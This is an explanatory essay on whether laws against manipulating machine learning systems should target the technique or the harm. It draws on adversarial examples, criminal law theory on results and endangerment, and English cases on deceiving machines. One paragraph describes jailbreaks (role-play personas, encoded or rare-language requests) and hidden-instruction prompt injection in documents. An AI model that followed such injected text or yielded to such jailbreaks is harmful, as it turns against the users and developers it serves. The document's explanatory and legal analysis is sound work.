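# Should rules on manipulating AI systems turn on the technique used or the harm caused?

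## What does it mean to manipulate an AI system, and how can a law define it?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples. For instance, a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program labels most pictures of stop signs correctly, without anyone writing down what a stop sign looks like. People can exploit the way those numbers work by wearing a pattern that defeats face recognition, wording a request so that a chatbot drops its restrictions, or putting stickers on a road sign so that a car misreads it. The pattern, the request and the altered sign are all *adversarial inputs*, meaning inputs designed to make a machine learning system give an answer its operator did not intend.

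Some people who manipulate AI systems want to cause an accident or steal money, while others want to cross a public square without a computer recording it. A legislature that wants to punish the first group but not the second has to decide what the offence consists of, and existing law offers limited help. Most anti-hacking statutes are based on *access without authorisation*, which means entering a computer, or part of one, without the right to do so. Lawyers disagree about how far these statutes apply to someone who manipulates an AI system without entering any computer.

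Lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Washington illustrated the difficulty with two invented cases in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). In the first, the founder of a driverless-car company learns from an engineer that defacing a stop sign in a certain way makes the car's detector read it as a speed limit. He takes his own fleet off the road and defaces the stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, and a person is hurt. In the second, a shoplifter wears makeup that makes a grocery store's face recognition cameras mistake her for another person, although she still looks like herself to the staff and other shoppers. Without the theft, she would just be someone who doesn't want a camera to identify her. She and the founder use the same technical principle, yet Calo and colleagues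 suspect that most people would consider avoiding face recognition a reasonable way to protect one's privacy and would put tricking a vehicle in a different class.

Calo and colleagues reject physical harm as the dividing line. A misled car will not always crash, and fooling a face recognition camera can also do harm, as the shoplifter example shows. They also mention that the founder has no right to alter a stop sign, whereas the shoplifter has every right to put makeup on her own face. That difference is real but of limited use, because someone could print the same misleading pattern on a poster and stand it in his own front garden, facing the road.

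### How a system goes wrong without a break-in

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, by the machine learning researcher Andrej Karpathy (2015), gives an example small enough to check by hand. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) receives ten numbers and answers yes or no. Training has given it a weight for each position. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀, then converts the score into a probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of zero gives exactly 50%, the decision threshold.

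| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Original input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shift | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The original input scores −3, which makes the probability of "yes" about 5%, so the answer is no. Someone then changes each of the input's ten numbers by 0.5, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, without changing the classifier. Each change adds 0.5 to the score, so together they raise it from −3 to 2 and the probability of "yes" to 88%.

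The shift looks large because the example has only ten numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288, so with weights of the same size, a shift of about 0.0004 in each number would raise the score by the same five points. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that, in general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, a shift of ε in every input raises the score by εmn. When n is large, a shift too small to see can therefore change the score substantially. Deep networks are not linear in this way, but their components are close enough to linear for the same method to work. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a network labelled a picture a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people can hardly see.

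An attacker can manipulate a system through its normal interface, without knowing its weights. According to a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST (2025), recent techniques can find a misleading input by observing how a system answers a series of queries, typically fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also develop the input on their own model and then use it on the target, because what misleads one model often misleads another.

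The shifts have to line up with the weights, because random noise pushes the score up in some places and down in others, and mostly cancels out. A pattern that mathematical search has tuned to a detector is therefore unlikely to be an accident, and finding one on a road sign is some evidence of its maker's intent. But many real attackers don't use mathematical search. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords), in which the people who got past it had cropped, masked or blurred their images. A statute that defined the forbidden technique by the mathematics would miss them, and one loose enough to include them might also cover a person who crops a photograph.

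A legislature also cannot count on engineers to eliminate the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on misleading examples, which cut its error rate on such inputs from 89.4% but still left it at 17.9%. More than a decade later, NIST still described defending these systems as an open challenge, with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### The kinds of manipulation

*Evasion* means making a recognition system fail to identify you, while *impersonation* means making it take you for someone else. NIST classes both as evasion, and cites printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer do either. The two are worth separating in law because an impersonator usually wants something that belongs to the other identity. ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. The people behind them were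 seeking unemployment benefits, and used masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures.

A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer set it to refuse. Users have done this by asking the model to play a character who has no rules, or by writing the request in a code or a rare language that its safety training did not cover. A *hidden instruction*, also called indirect prompt injection, is text that someone places in a document or web page so that an AI reading it for someone else follows it. This works because a language model receives instructions and reading material through the same channel, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. A jailbreaker manipulates a system they are using, whereas a hidden instruction comes from someone outside the conversation, and the user is often the victim.

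*Sensor spoofing* means feeding false information about the world to a sensor, such as a camera, a satellite receiver or a lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Examples include the doctored stop sign and a transmitter that imitates navigation satellite signals.

In *data poisoning*, someone alters the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite an experiment on a healthcare dataset in which poisoning changed dosages by 359% for a tenth of the patients. That case is easy to condemn, but they find it harder to say when innocuous inputs become malicious if a system is open-ended and learns from whatever its users type, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. Calo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lender invites the public to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious.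 Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarding and rate them all as cautious, and one of them, a skateboarder, gets a loan and defaults. It is unclear whether the teenagers sabotaged the model or just answered the question they were asked.

The definition of an adversarial input depends on what the operator intended, which makes it hard to use in a law. If the operator invited contributions and set no terms, there may be no clear intention to violate. Even when the intention is clear, a statute that made "an answer the operator did not intend" the only element of the offence would let a private company's wishes determine what is a crime.

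### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers routinely break an offence into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US legislatures to adapt, divides the outward elements into conduct, attendant circumstances and results, and requires a mental state along with them. In the founder's case, the conduct is defacing the sign. An attendant circumstance is a fact that must be true at the time, such as the sign being a working road sign and not a prop. The result is the collision. The mental state is what he wanted, knew or ignored about each of these.

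Not every offence has all the parts. A *conduct crime* is complete once the forbidden act is done, whatever follows, while a *result crime* requires proof that the act caused a stated harm. Speeding, in Saylor Academy's criminal law textbook, is a conduct crime that requires only the act, so a driver five miles an hour over the limit is guilty even if the road was empty and she had no idea how fast she was going. The same textbook defines burglary as breaking into a home at night with the intent to commit a felony inside. Lawyers call this an *ulterior intent*, an intention to achieve something beyond the act itself. The offence is complete even if the police arrest the burglar in the hallway before he commits the felony. For a result crime, the prosecutor must also show that the harm would not have happened without the act and that a reasonable person could have foreseen it. Theorists have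 long disagreed about whether results should matter this much, given how much they depend on luck.

The Code ranks four mental states. The founder acts with *purpose* towards a crash if he is trying to cause one. He acts with *knowledge* if he wants only bad headlines for his rival but is aware that a crash is practically certain. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, when ignoring that risk is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. *Negligence* means that he never thought of the risk, though he should have. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists the same four in descending order of blame, and Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, considers these provisions the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law.

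The Model Penal Code's definitions of mental states are still a template. Federal statutes use dozens of mental-state terms and often leave them undefined, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its overview *Mens Rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). When a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness. Anyone who drafts an offence of misleading AI systems would do better to specify the mental state in the statute.

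Adversarial inputs are hard to classify by mental state because the person who makes one seldom knows whether it will work. Calo and colleagues point out that a car whose camera misreads a sign might still detect it with lidar, and that a deployed system may filter out a suspicious input. Since practical certainty will be rare, most serious cases would probably depend on showing purpose or recklessness.

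Intent also differs from motive. Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is why. In the textbook's example, a mother shoots the man whom a jury has just acquitted of raping her daughter. Her motive may win sympathy and a lighter sentence, but the killing is murder because she intended it. Similarly, a dissident might wear printed glasses to get past a dictatorship's cameras, a use of adversarial inputs that Siva Kumar and colleagues defend, and a fugitive might wear the same glasses to reach his next victim. Both intend to defeat the camera. If the offence is "intentionally defeating a face recognition system", they are equally guilty, and the dissident's reasons count only at sentencing. A legislature can change this by writing certain reasons into the offence as an ulterior intent, as the law of burglary does by requiring that the intruder plan to commit a felony.

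### Four model rules

With these parts a drafter can build four quite different offences. Each fits in a sentence.

- Technique rule: anyone who knowingly presents an adversarial input to a machine learning system without its operator's consent commits an offence.
- Harm rule: anyone who misleads a machine learning system and so causes injury, damage or financial loss, being at least reckless about that harm, commits an offence.
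- Danger rule: anyone who misleads a machine learning system and so recklessly creates a serious risk of death or injury commits an offence, even if nobody is hurt.
- Purpose rule: anyone who misleads a machine learning system in order to injure, steal, defraud or destroy property commits an offence, even if the plan fails.

The stop sign and makeup examples each have two versions, giving four cases for testing the drafts. Suppose that whoever altered the sign knew cars might run it.

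| | Sign altered, person hurt | Sign altered, nobody hurt | Makeup worn for privacy | Makeup worn to steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique rule | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Harm rule | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if the trick caused the loss |
| Danger rule | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Purpose rule | Guilty if a crash was the aim | Guilty if a crash was the aim | Not guilty | Guilty |

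The technique rule is the easiest to prove, but it would expose both the woman who dislikes cameras and the founder to prosecution. A legislature could narrow it, for instance to inputs that mislead vehicles. The law would then treat the two cases differently, but only because its drafters had already judged where the trick is dangerous and written that judgment into the definition.

Under the harm rule, the privacy-minded woman commits no offence, and the founder's guilt depends on his competitor's engineering. If the competitor's cars have a lidar that catches the altered sign, the same act is no offence. The law of attempt, which does not require a bad result, would cover some of these cases, but generally only against someone who was trying to cause the harm. Causation is also hard to prove against the shoplifter, because she wore the makeup only to lower her chance of being noticed,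 and a prosecutor would have to show that without it the store would have kept its goods.

The danger rule treats the founder the same whether or not a car crashes, and it doesn't apply to either woman, since neither puts anybody at risk of injury. The shoplifter is still liable for theft, as she would be without any law about AI. The word "recklessly" makes a person's reasons relevant, because taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. An engineer who tests an altered sign on a closed track creates little risk and has a good reason for it.

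The purpose rule separates the two women most clearly. The shoplifter is guilty even if a guard stops her at the door, and the other woman has done nothing the rule prohibits. The rule works less well in the road cases. The founder could say that he wanted his rival's cars to look unreliable and hoped nobody would be hurt, and a jury might believe him. The drafters could make knowledge sufficient, but then the prosecutor would have to prove that the founder was practically certain of a crash, which he probably was not. A teenager who doctors a sign just to see what the cars will do is not guilty under this rule, even if the junction is busy.

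## Why do criminal law theorists disagree over whether results should count?

Suppose Dana and Karl independently paste the same misleading pattern onto stop signs at different junctions. Both want a driverless car to run the sign and kill somebody. At Dana's junction, the car drives on, hits a van and kills the van's driver. At Karl's, the car also misreads the sign, but its lidar detects a van and it brakes in time. Dana has committed murder, while Karl has committed attempted murder, which most American states would punish less severely.

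The gap can be even wider when nobody wants a crash. Suppose Dana and Karl only wanted to film confused cars, though they knew that somebody might die. Under the Model Penal Code, Dana is guilty of manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and Karl of reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour. The law professor Stephen Schulhofer, in *Harm and Punishment* (1974), points out an odd consequence. Someone who kills through negligence, without noticing the danger, commits a third-degree felony, which is a more serious crime than Karl's, even though Karl noticed the danger and went ahead. Similarly, under English law, a careless driver faces a fine if nobody dies and up to five years in prison if somebody does.

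The Model Penal Code's drafters didn't think results should matter much. They gave most attempts the same grade as the completed crime, because a person who fails is no less dangerous than one who succeeds. They made an exception for the gravest felonies, including murder. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, suspects the exception was political, since equal grades for a killing and a failed attempt to kill would have struck the public as absurd. Most states kept lighter penalties for attempts in general.

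Philosophers call it *moral luck* when the blame a person deserves seems to depend on something outside her control. Dana and Karl differ only in *outcome luck*, or luck in how an act turns out.

### The case for punishing both alike

Schulhofer imagines two men, A and B, who shoot their wives, intending to kill. The bullets lodge in the same part of the brain. A's wife dies, while a remarkable operation saves B's. Schulhofer doubts that people would generally agree that A is more culpable. In a second version, A regrets the shot at once, flies in the country's best neurosurgeon and does everything he can, but his wife dies anyway. B tries to stop anyone from finding or treating his wife, but the neighbours have heard the shot and the police get her to hospital in time. Still, only A has committed murder. Schulhofer argues that such a law lets "the invisible hand of Fate" determine how bad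 an act was.

Schulhofer then looks for a purpose of punishment that would justify the difference. If punishment should match moral fault, it should depend on what people did, meant and knew, and Dana and Karl are equal in all three. If the purpose is to reform offenders or keep dangerous ones away from the public, their history and character matter more, and Karl's failure might make him more likely to try again. The threat of punishment can deter people only before they know how their actions will turn out. Retaliation does support a difference, but Schulhofer notes that most American jurisdictions had rejected it as a goal.

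Equal treatment could mean more punishment for Karl or less for Dana. Schulhofer mostly leaves open which it should be. But he would give reckless or negligent drivers who kill someone the same mild penalties that now apply when nobody dies, because he expects juries and prosecutors to resist long prison terms for driving that hurt no one.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan have built a theory of criminal law on the same idea. In *Results don't Matter*, Ferzan and Alexander (2011) argue that a person deserves blame and punishment for choosing to risk harm to others for insufficient reasons, whether or not the harm follows. Their argument, as Walen explains in a review of their book *Crime and Culpability*, is that normal people control their choices whatever the circumstances, but do not have the same control over what happens once they have released a risk. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse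 (2012), in *The Locus of Culpability*, therefore place all culpability in the act that unleashes the risk. While Karl stands at the sign with the pattern half attached, he can still peel it off. On this view, once he has driven away and can no longer stop the next car, he has done everything he can be blamed for, and so has Dana.

The theory has consequences that many lawyers would resist. In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons lists among the theory's claims that only the last act of risk creation should suffice for liability and that the offender must always have been aware of the risk. Under the first claim, police who stopped Karl on his way to the junction, with the pattern in his car and a written plan, could not charge him with a crime. Under the second, a prosecutor could not charge someone who pasted a pattern onto a stop sign without thinking about traffic.

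Michael Moore, whose book *Placing Blame* defends the relevance of results, attacks the premise about control on the ground that luck affects much more than outcomes. Suppose a third person, Lena, sets out with the same pattern and the same plan, but finds a police car parked at the junction and goes home. She was lucky in her circumstances, as other people are lucky to have grown up without any wish to kill strangers. If luck cancelled responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Alexander and Ferzan reply that luck in character and opportunity is different from luck in results and does not undermine responsibility. This seems right about Lena, who never put anyone at risk and so did nothing comparable to what Karl did. But the reply also replaces the claim that people answer only for what they control with the claim that their choices are the proper thing to judge, which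 Moore disputes.

### The case for punishing the killer more

In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the philosopher Antony Duff denies that Dana and Karl did the same thing, because Dana killed a man and Karl only tried to. Duff regards punishment as a way of telling offenders and everyone else what censure a crime deserves, so it matters that the message describes the crime correctly.

He supports this by observing that Karl cannot be glad during the attack if the car stops, because to him the plan has failed. If Karl later sees what he did as he should, he will be relieved that he did not become a killer. A court that wants to bring him to that view has to condemn the attack and also convey that its failure was a good thing, which it cannot tell Dana.

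The version with the film is different because neither of them was aiming at a crash. They could hope throughout that nobody would get hurt, and be horrified if somebody did. Duff, who mainly discusses careless drivers, argues that a court should presume that someone who causes a death this way is already distressed by it, since nothing in her action rules that out. The court doesn't have to use her sentence to teach her that the death was terrible, so a modest increase is enough. Duff considers the jump from a fine to five years in prison unwarranted. He and Schulhofer agree that the law exaggerates the difference in such cases, although Duff thinks the law should still mark some difference.

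Some theorists compare recklessness to gambling. They argue that someone who gambles with other people's lives should be punished if she loses, but that it would be unfair to punish her as much if she wins. Schulhofer answers that by making the conduct a crime, the legislature has already decided that nobody may take this gamble. The wrong therefore lies in taking the gamble, which Karl also did.

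Schulhofer answered the general claim that success makes a person more culpable by arguing that too few people share the intuition. He was probably wrong about that. Robinson cites empirical studies he conducted with the psychologist John Darley as evidence that ordinary people do think results affect blame. But Schulhofer also doubted that the criminal law should teach this view even if it is popular, and suggested that people may tolerate the existing pattern because they overlook how much of it depends on chance. Robinson's practical answer is that people cooperate with the criminal law partly because they think it just, and that a code that gave no weight to deaths would lose some of that trust. This is a good reason for a legislature to be cautious, but it doesn't show that Dana is more to blame than Karl.

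The van driver's family also has a grievance that nobody at Karl's junction has. Schulhofer would address it mainly through civil law. Two equally careless people would receive the same criminal penalty, and the one who hurt somebody would also pay compensation. That seems adequate for a broken arm, but after a killing, relatives may care less about money than about hearing a court declare that Dana killed the driver. *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* describes a position held by Andrew Simester that would give them this declaration. Simester thinks that causing harm is a worse wrong and that the name of the crime should reflect this, but that it doesn't make the offender more blameworthy or justify a heavier punishment. Dana would be convicted of murder and Karl of attempted murder, with equal sentences. Simester rejects the argument from control and doesn't rely on it for this view.

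Another reason to require results is to restrain the state. Whether someone died is easier to establish than how large a risk was, so police who may act on risk alone can intervene earlier and on thinner evidence. *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* (Cahill, 2007) reports that even Andrew Ashworth, who otherwise sides with the sceptics about results, worried that punishing reckless near misses as attempts would considerably extend the criminal law and police powers. Requiring results protects Karl but does little for Dana. Schulhofer cites cases in which American courts convicted dangerous drivers of second-degree murder after a death and sentenced a few of them to life. Hindsight makes Dana's position worse, because people significantly overestimate how large a risk was once they know that the harm occurred, according to research Robinson cites. A jury would probably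 judge Dana's film stunt more dangerous than Karl's, although the two were identical.

### How the law punishes without a result

Both camps want to punish Karl for something. If he wanted a crash, the law of attempt is enough to do so. Duff explains in *Criminalizing Endangerment* that an attempt is a failed attack: the attacker intends the harm, so the plan has failed if no harm occurs. In endangerment, the harm is a possible side effect of something else the person is doing. English and American law punish failed attacks in general, but have no equally general offence for creating a danger that causes no harm.

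The Karl who only wanted a film falls into that gap. He was reckless about killing, so a prosecutor might think of charging him with attempted reckless homicide. Cahill found that nearly every American court to consider this offence had rejected it, with Colorado as the exception. The usual objection is that an attempt requires an intention, and nobody can intend to do something recklessly. Cahill thinks the theoretical objections either are unpersuasive or would also count against having a general law of attempt. Legislatures cover much the same conduct with endangerment offences.

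An offence with an ulterior intent, such as burglary, is another way to punish someone before any harm occurs. Its drafters have to decide which later consequence the offender must have intended. Johnson, in *Understanding General and Specific Intent* (2016), breaks a shooting into steps: a man squeezes the trigger, the gun fires, the bullet strikes a body and the victim dies. American courts treat an intention to fire the gun, or to make contact with the body, as an intention to do the forbidden act. They treat an intention to kill as a further intention, because death is the harm the law is meant to prevent. Karl's act has similar steps. He pastes the pattern, the detector misreads the sign, the car fails to stop and somebody dies. A statute that requires only an "intent to mislead a detector" stops at the second step, so it would cover a bored teenager who wanted only to fool the detector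 as well as someone who wanted to kill. A rule based on purpose has to require an intention to bring about the last step, or to commit another real wrong such as theft.

Endangerment offences require neither a result nor a wish for one, but a single offence covering every unacceptable risk is hard to write. People create risks whenever they build a factory, drive to the theatre or open an umbrella. Robinson explains that whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what the activity is good for. Dynamiting may be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. A general offence can require people to weigh these factors but cannot specify in advance which risks are acceptable.

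The alternative is a list of specific offences. Cahill calls a code with a few broad rules "thin" and one with many narrow rules "thick". He sees merits in both, but thinks mixing them indiscriminately makes a poor code, and that American legislatures increasingly do so. A specific offence of doctoring road signs to mislead cars, for example, would tell people more clearly what to avoid. But if the state already had a general offence of reckless endangerment with a different penalty, Karl's sentence could depend on which offence the prosecutor charged.

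### Danger to a person and danger in general

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, describe a driver who goes round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If another car is coming, the driver puts someone at risk, even if the cars miss each other. German lawyers call this *concrete* danger. If the road is empty, nobody is at risk, but the driver could not have known that. This is a form of *abstract* danger, in which the prosecutor need not show that anyone in particular was in danger. The German criminal code sets a maximum of one year in prison for driving while unfit through drink, and five years if the driver thereby endangers a person or valuable property.

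Karl created a concrete danger if a van was crossing when the car ran his sign. If a road worker removed the pattern before any car arrived, the danger was only abstract. The Model Penal Code's reckless endangerment offence covers both, because it applies to conduct that "places or may place" somebody in danger.

Even concrete danger is hard to define. Someone who knew the car's speed, the condition of its brakes and the range of its lidar could have predicted that it would stop, so it is unclear in what sense the van driver was ever at risk. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that understanding risk as probability cannot account for most endangerment offences, including most state offences modelled on the Code's. A statute that required proof of concrete danger would invite expert witnesses to argue about whether the car's backup sensors had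 made a collision impossible.

Lawyers also use "abstract danger" for rules that cover people who create no unreasonable risk. Duff and Marshall's example is the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. Some drivers over the limit are still fit to drive, and a few may know this from tests. Duff and Marshall object that calling their driving "abstract endangerment" hides the fact that it isn't dangerous.

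They still think such a rule can be justified. A government could begin by urging people to drive safely, but some would ignore the advice and others would not know what it required. It could recommend a maximum number of drinks, but many drivers overrate their own abilities and would make exceptions for themselves. A fixed limit avoids these problems. If the limit reduces deaths and does not burden people unreasonably, citizens ought to obey it, and those who exceed it do something wrong even when they endanger nobody.

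A technique rule for adversarial inputs would need a justification of this kind. The case is plausible for patterns that mislead vehicles, because few people need to display one beside a public road, and those who do cannot easily predict how every passing car will react. The case is much weaker for a ban that also covers makeup. A permit system could exempt engineers who test road signs, but an engineer who worked just as safely without a permit would still be breaking the law.

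The argument also assumes that legislators judge risks better than the people they regulate. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, gives the example of under-age possession of alcohol. The risk is abstract in two ways, because a young person may be mature and may never drink the alcohol. He notes that defenders of such laws mainly emphasise that individuals assess their own cases badly. Legislators can also make mistakes, especially about a technology that changes faster than they revise statutes.

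### When the harm depends on someone else's choice

Suppose Dana found her pattern in a security researcher's paper, which included a print-ready file. The researcher never touched a sign. Whether anybody died depended on what Dana freely chose to do with the file.

The criminal law theorist Andreas von Hirsch calls harms like this *remote*. Duff and Marshall discuss a similar case, in which someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a car and a thief takes them and shoots somebody. On one view, the owner can fairly be held responsible for the shooting only if he was involved in the thief's project, for instance by leaving the gun there to help. On another view, citizens have some duty to consider how their actions might make it easier for others to do harm. The researcher would not be responsible on the first view unless she meant to help people like Dana, but she might be on the second if she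 could have made the same scientific point without the printable file.

Duff and Marshall find the second view plausible but hard to turn into law, because people disagree about how much care they owe. A researcher told to "take reasonable care not to help criminals" would know very little about what the law requires. A legislature is therefore likely to write more specific rules, as it does when it requires gun owners to hold a licence and lock up their weapons. Those rules again cover some people who create no danger. The problem is worse for publications than for guns, because the manufacturer can use the same file to learn what to repair that Dana can use to learn how to mislead a car.

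Harm can also depend on many people doing the same thing. Data poisoning can work this way, as with the teenagers who rated thousands of skateboarding pictures as cautious. A single false rating would hardly have changed the lender's model. Under a harm rule, a prosecutor would struggle to show that any one contributor caused the bad loan, unless the contributors had acted together. A rule against submitting false ratings would be easier to apply, but it would criminalize even one false rating submitted carelessly.

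### Rules for citizens and rules for courts

Some of the dispute about results comes from using one definition for two purposes. Robinson (1990), in *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication*, separates rules that set out in advance what people may do from principles that courts use afterwards to decide how much blame an offender deserves. Citizens need rules that are short, clear and easy to remember, while courts need room to consider what the defendant knew, how serious the lapse was and whether there was an excuse. In Robinson's scheme, results belong mainly to the principles for courts, where they affect the grade of the offence.

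He thinks that the Model Penal Code confuses the two, because it defines recklessness and negligence but never states separately which risks it prohibits. Suppose that an artist paints a mural beside a road, with no reason to know that cars will read part of it as a speed limit sign. A court rightly acquits her because she wasn't culpable. Other artists may conclude that such murals are allowed, although the court decided only that this artist didn't deserve punishment.

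Robinson has drafted separate codes for the two audiences. His code of conduct tells citizens not to create a substantial and unjustified risk of a harm that the code makes criminal, with an exception for risks that people commonly take and the community generally considers lawful. His code for courts adds that the risk must be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. The same approach to road signs might produce these two texts:

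- For citizens: do not alter a road sign, or place anything near a road that is likely to make a vehicle misread it, without the road authority's permission.
- For courts: convict a person who broke this rule only if she knew that a vehicle might misread the road and her disregard of that risk was a gross departure from law-abiding conduct. Treat the offence as more serious if she put someone in danger, and as more serious again if she wanted a crash.

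The artist broke the first rule and should repaint her wall, but she can't be convicted under the second. Dana and Karl broke the first rule in the same way, when each pasted up the pattern. Schulhofer and Duff could both accept it as it stands, but they would disagree about whether to instruct courts to treat the offence as more serious still if somebody dies.

Under a harm rule alone, Karl could not have known in advance whether he was allowed to alter the sign, because his guilt would depend on the next car's lidar.

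Intent is harder to assign solely to the rules for citizens or the rules for courts. Robinson generally leaves mental states to the courts, except for the special intention in offences such as attempt, where it helps define the forbidden conduct. For example, if the legislature wants to forbid misleading makeup only when the wearer intends to steal, it has to mention theft in the rule that citizens read.

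## Can the law say that a machine has been deceived?

In England in the 1990s, using a false coin to get a chocolate bar from a vending machine was theft, but using one to run a launderette's washing machine might have been no offence beyond dishonestly using the electricity. *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1999), a consultation paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains that a wash is a service, and English law had no offence of stealing a service. Dishonestly obtaining one was generally a crime only if the customer did it by deception, and only a human mind could be deceived.

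The same problem affects any rule that punishes people for misleading an AI system in order to defraud. If fraud requires that a person hold a false belief, someone who tricks a lending model into granting a loan may not have defrauded anybody when no employee looked at the application.

### A doctrine with little authority behind it

Lawyers usually cite *Davies v Flackett*, a 1972 English case about a motorist who drove out of an automatic car park without paying. A published digest gives the principle that nobody can deceive a machine, since it has no mind, but adds that this may not hold for the Theft Acts. Those Acts contained the main deception offences, so the case is weak authority where prosecutors needed an answer. The Law Commission found "little direct authority" for the principle, although it considered the point settled. It cited a trial judge's ruling, also from 1972, that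 jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception.

Courts could often avoid the problem by finding a human who had been deceived. In 2004 Germany sought the extradition of a bank employee who had allegedly used two colleagues' passwords to send more than $15 million to an account in Amsterdam. He argued that he had deceived only a computer. According to the Law Gazette's report, the court agreed that English law did not recognise the deception of a machine. But the Amsterdam bank had credited the money only provisionally until he sent three messages confirming the transfer, and those messages had deceived people. If software had handled the confirmations too, his argument might have succeeded.

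Parliament had already dealt with machines in a few specific laws, including the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, which made it forgery to create a false document, disc or similar "instrument" to make a machine respond to it as if it were genuine. Prosecutors tried to use this provision against Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen, who had got into British Telecom's Prestel information service with other people's customer numbers and passwords. The two men altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, though mainly to show off their skill.

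A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). After struggling to identify the false instrument, the prosecution had settled on the part of Prestel's own computer that briefly held the number and password while checking them. The Lords held that this part did not "record or store" the information, because those words imply keeping it for an appreciable time so that it can be retrieved later. The Court of Appeal had also noticed the absurdity of treating the same machine as both the victim of the deception and the false instrument used to deceive it, but the Lords did not need to consider this point.

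The 1981 Act had already dealt with whether a machine can be deceived for the purposes of forgery, so the case did not depend on that question. It shows that a statute written with machines in mind can still fail if its drafters expected a different kind of trick. The Court of Appeal described the men's conduct as dishonestly gaining access by a trick, which was not then a crime, and left it to Parliament to make it one. Parliament did so in 1990 with offences based on unauthorised access.

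### Lies, screwdrivers and pinball machines

The Law Commission considered closing the remaining gap by declaring that a machine can be deceived, but provisionally rejected the idea. It pointed out that someone can get a free game in an amusement arcade by feeding the machine false data or using a screwdriver. It would be odd to punish only the first method. It would also be odd to protect services guarded by machines but ignore the person who climbs a fence to watch a football match.

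The Commission also doubted that anyone could say clearly what counts as lying to a machine. When the Commission suggested a similar idea earlier, the British Computer Society asked whether a player who tilts a pinball machine deceives it by implicitly misrepresenting where the horizontal is. The Commission preferred to extend the law of theft to people who use a service without meeting the provider's conditions for payment.

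Adversarial inputs raise the pinball question in practice. In the ten-number classifier described earlier, small shifts in the input turn a "no" into a "yes" without asserting anything. They affect the score much as tilting the table affects the ball. By contrast, a false salary on a loan form is a statement that would also mislead a human clerk. A law against lying to machines will clearly cover the false salary, but it may not cover the input shifts.

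A civil judge was more willing than the Commission to extend the idea of deceit. Renault offered members of a British pilots' association discounts on new cars through a company called Fleetpro. *Defrauding a machine* (2007), a blog post on the resulting lawsuit, reports that only three of the 217 orders Fleetpro sent in under the scheme came from members. Fleetpro's director had placed the others and passed the discounts to brokers, who sold the cars to the public. Nobody at Renault had considered whether the orders qualified, since a dealer's employee just typed a code into a computer.

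Judge Richard Seymour held that this was deceit. He reasoned that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine if its owner has set it up to process a transaction in a particular way, and it would not have processed the transaction that way if given the correct information. This test requires a false input and a changed output, but not a belief. Renault still recovered nothing for the deceit. The law professor Andrew Tettenborn explains that it had made a profit on the cars, though a smaller one than on ordinary sales, and had not proved that the buyers would otherwise have paid the normal price. The trick had succeeded more than two hundred times without a provable loss, so a criminal law has to specify whether it is about the trick or the loss.

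### Britain punishes the attempt to gain

The Fraud Act 2006 abolished the main deception offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending by it to make a gain, cause someone a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the defendant must know that it is or might be. The maximum sentence for fraud is ten years.

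Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a "system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no human deals with it. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had thought the provision unnecessary, but the government did not want liability to depend on whether a false statement reached a person.

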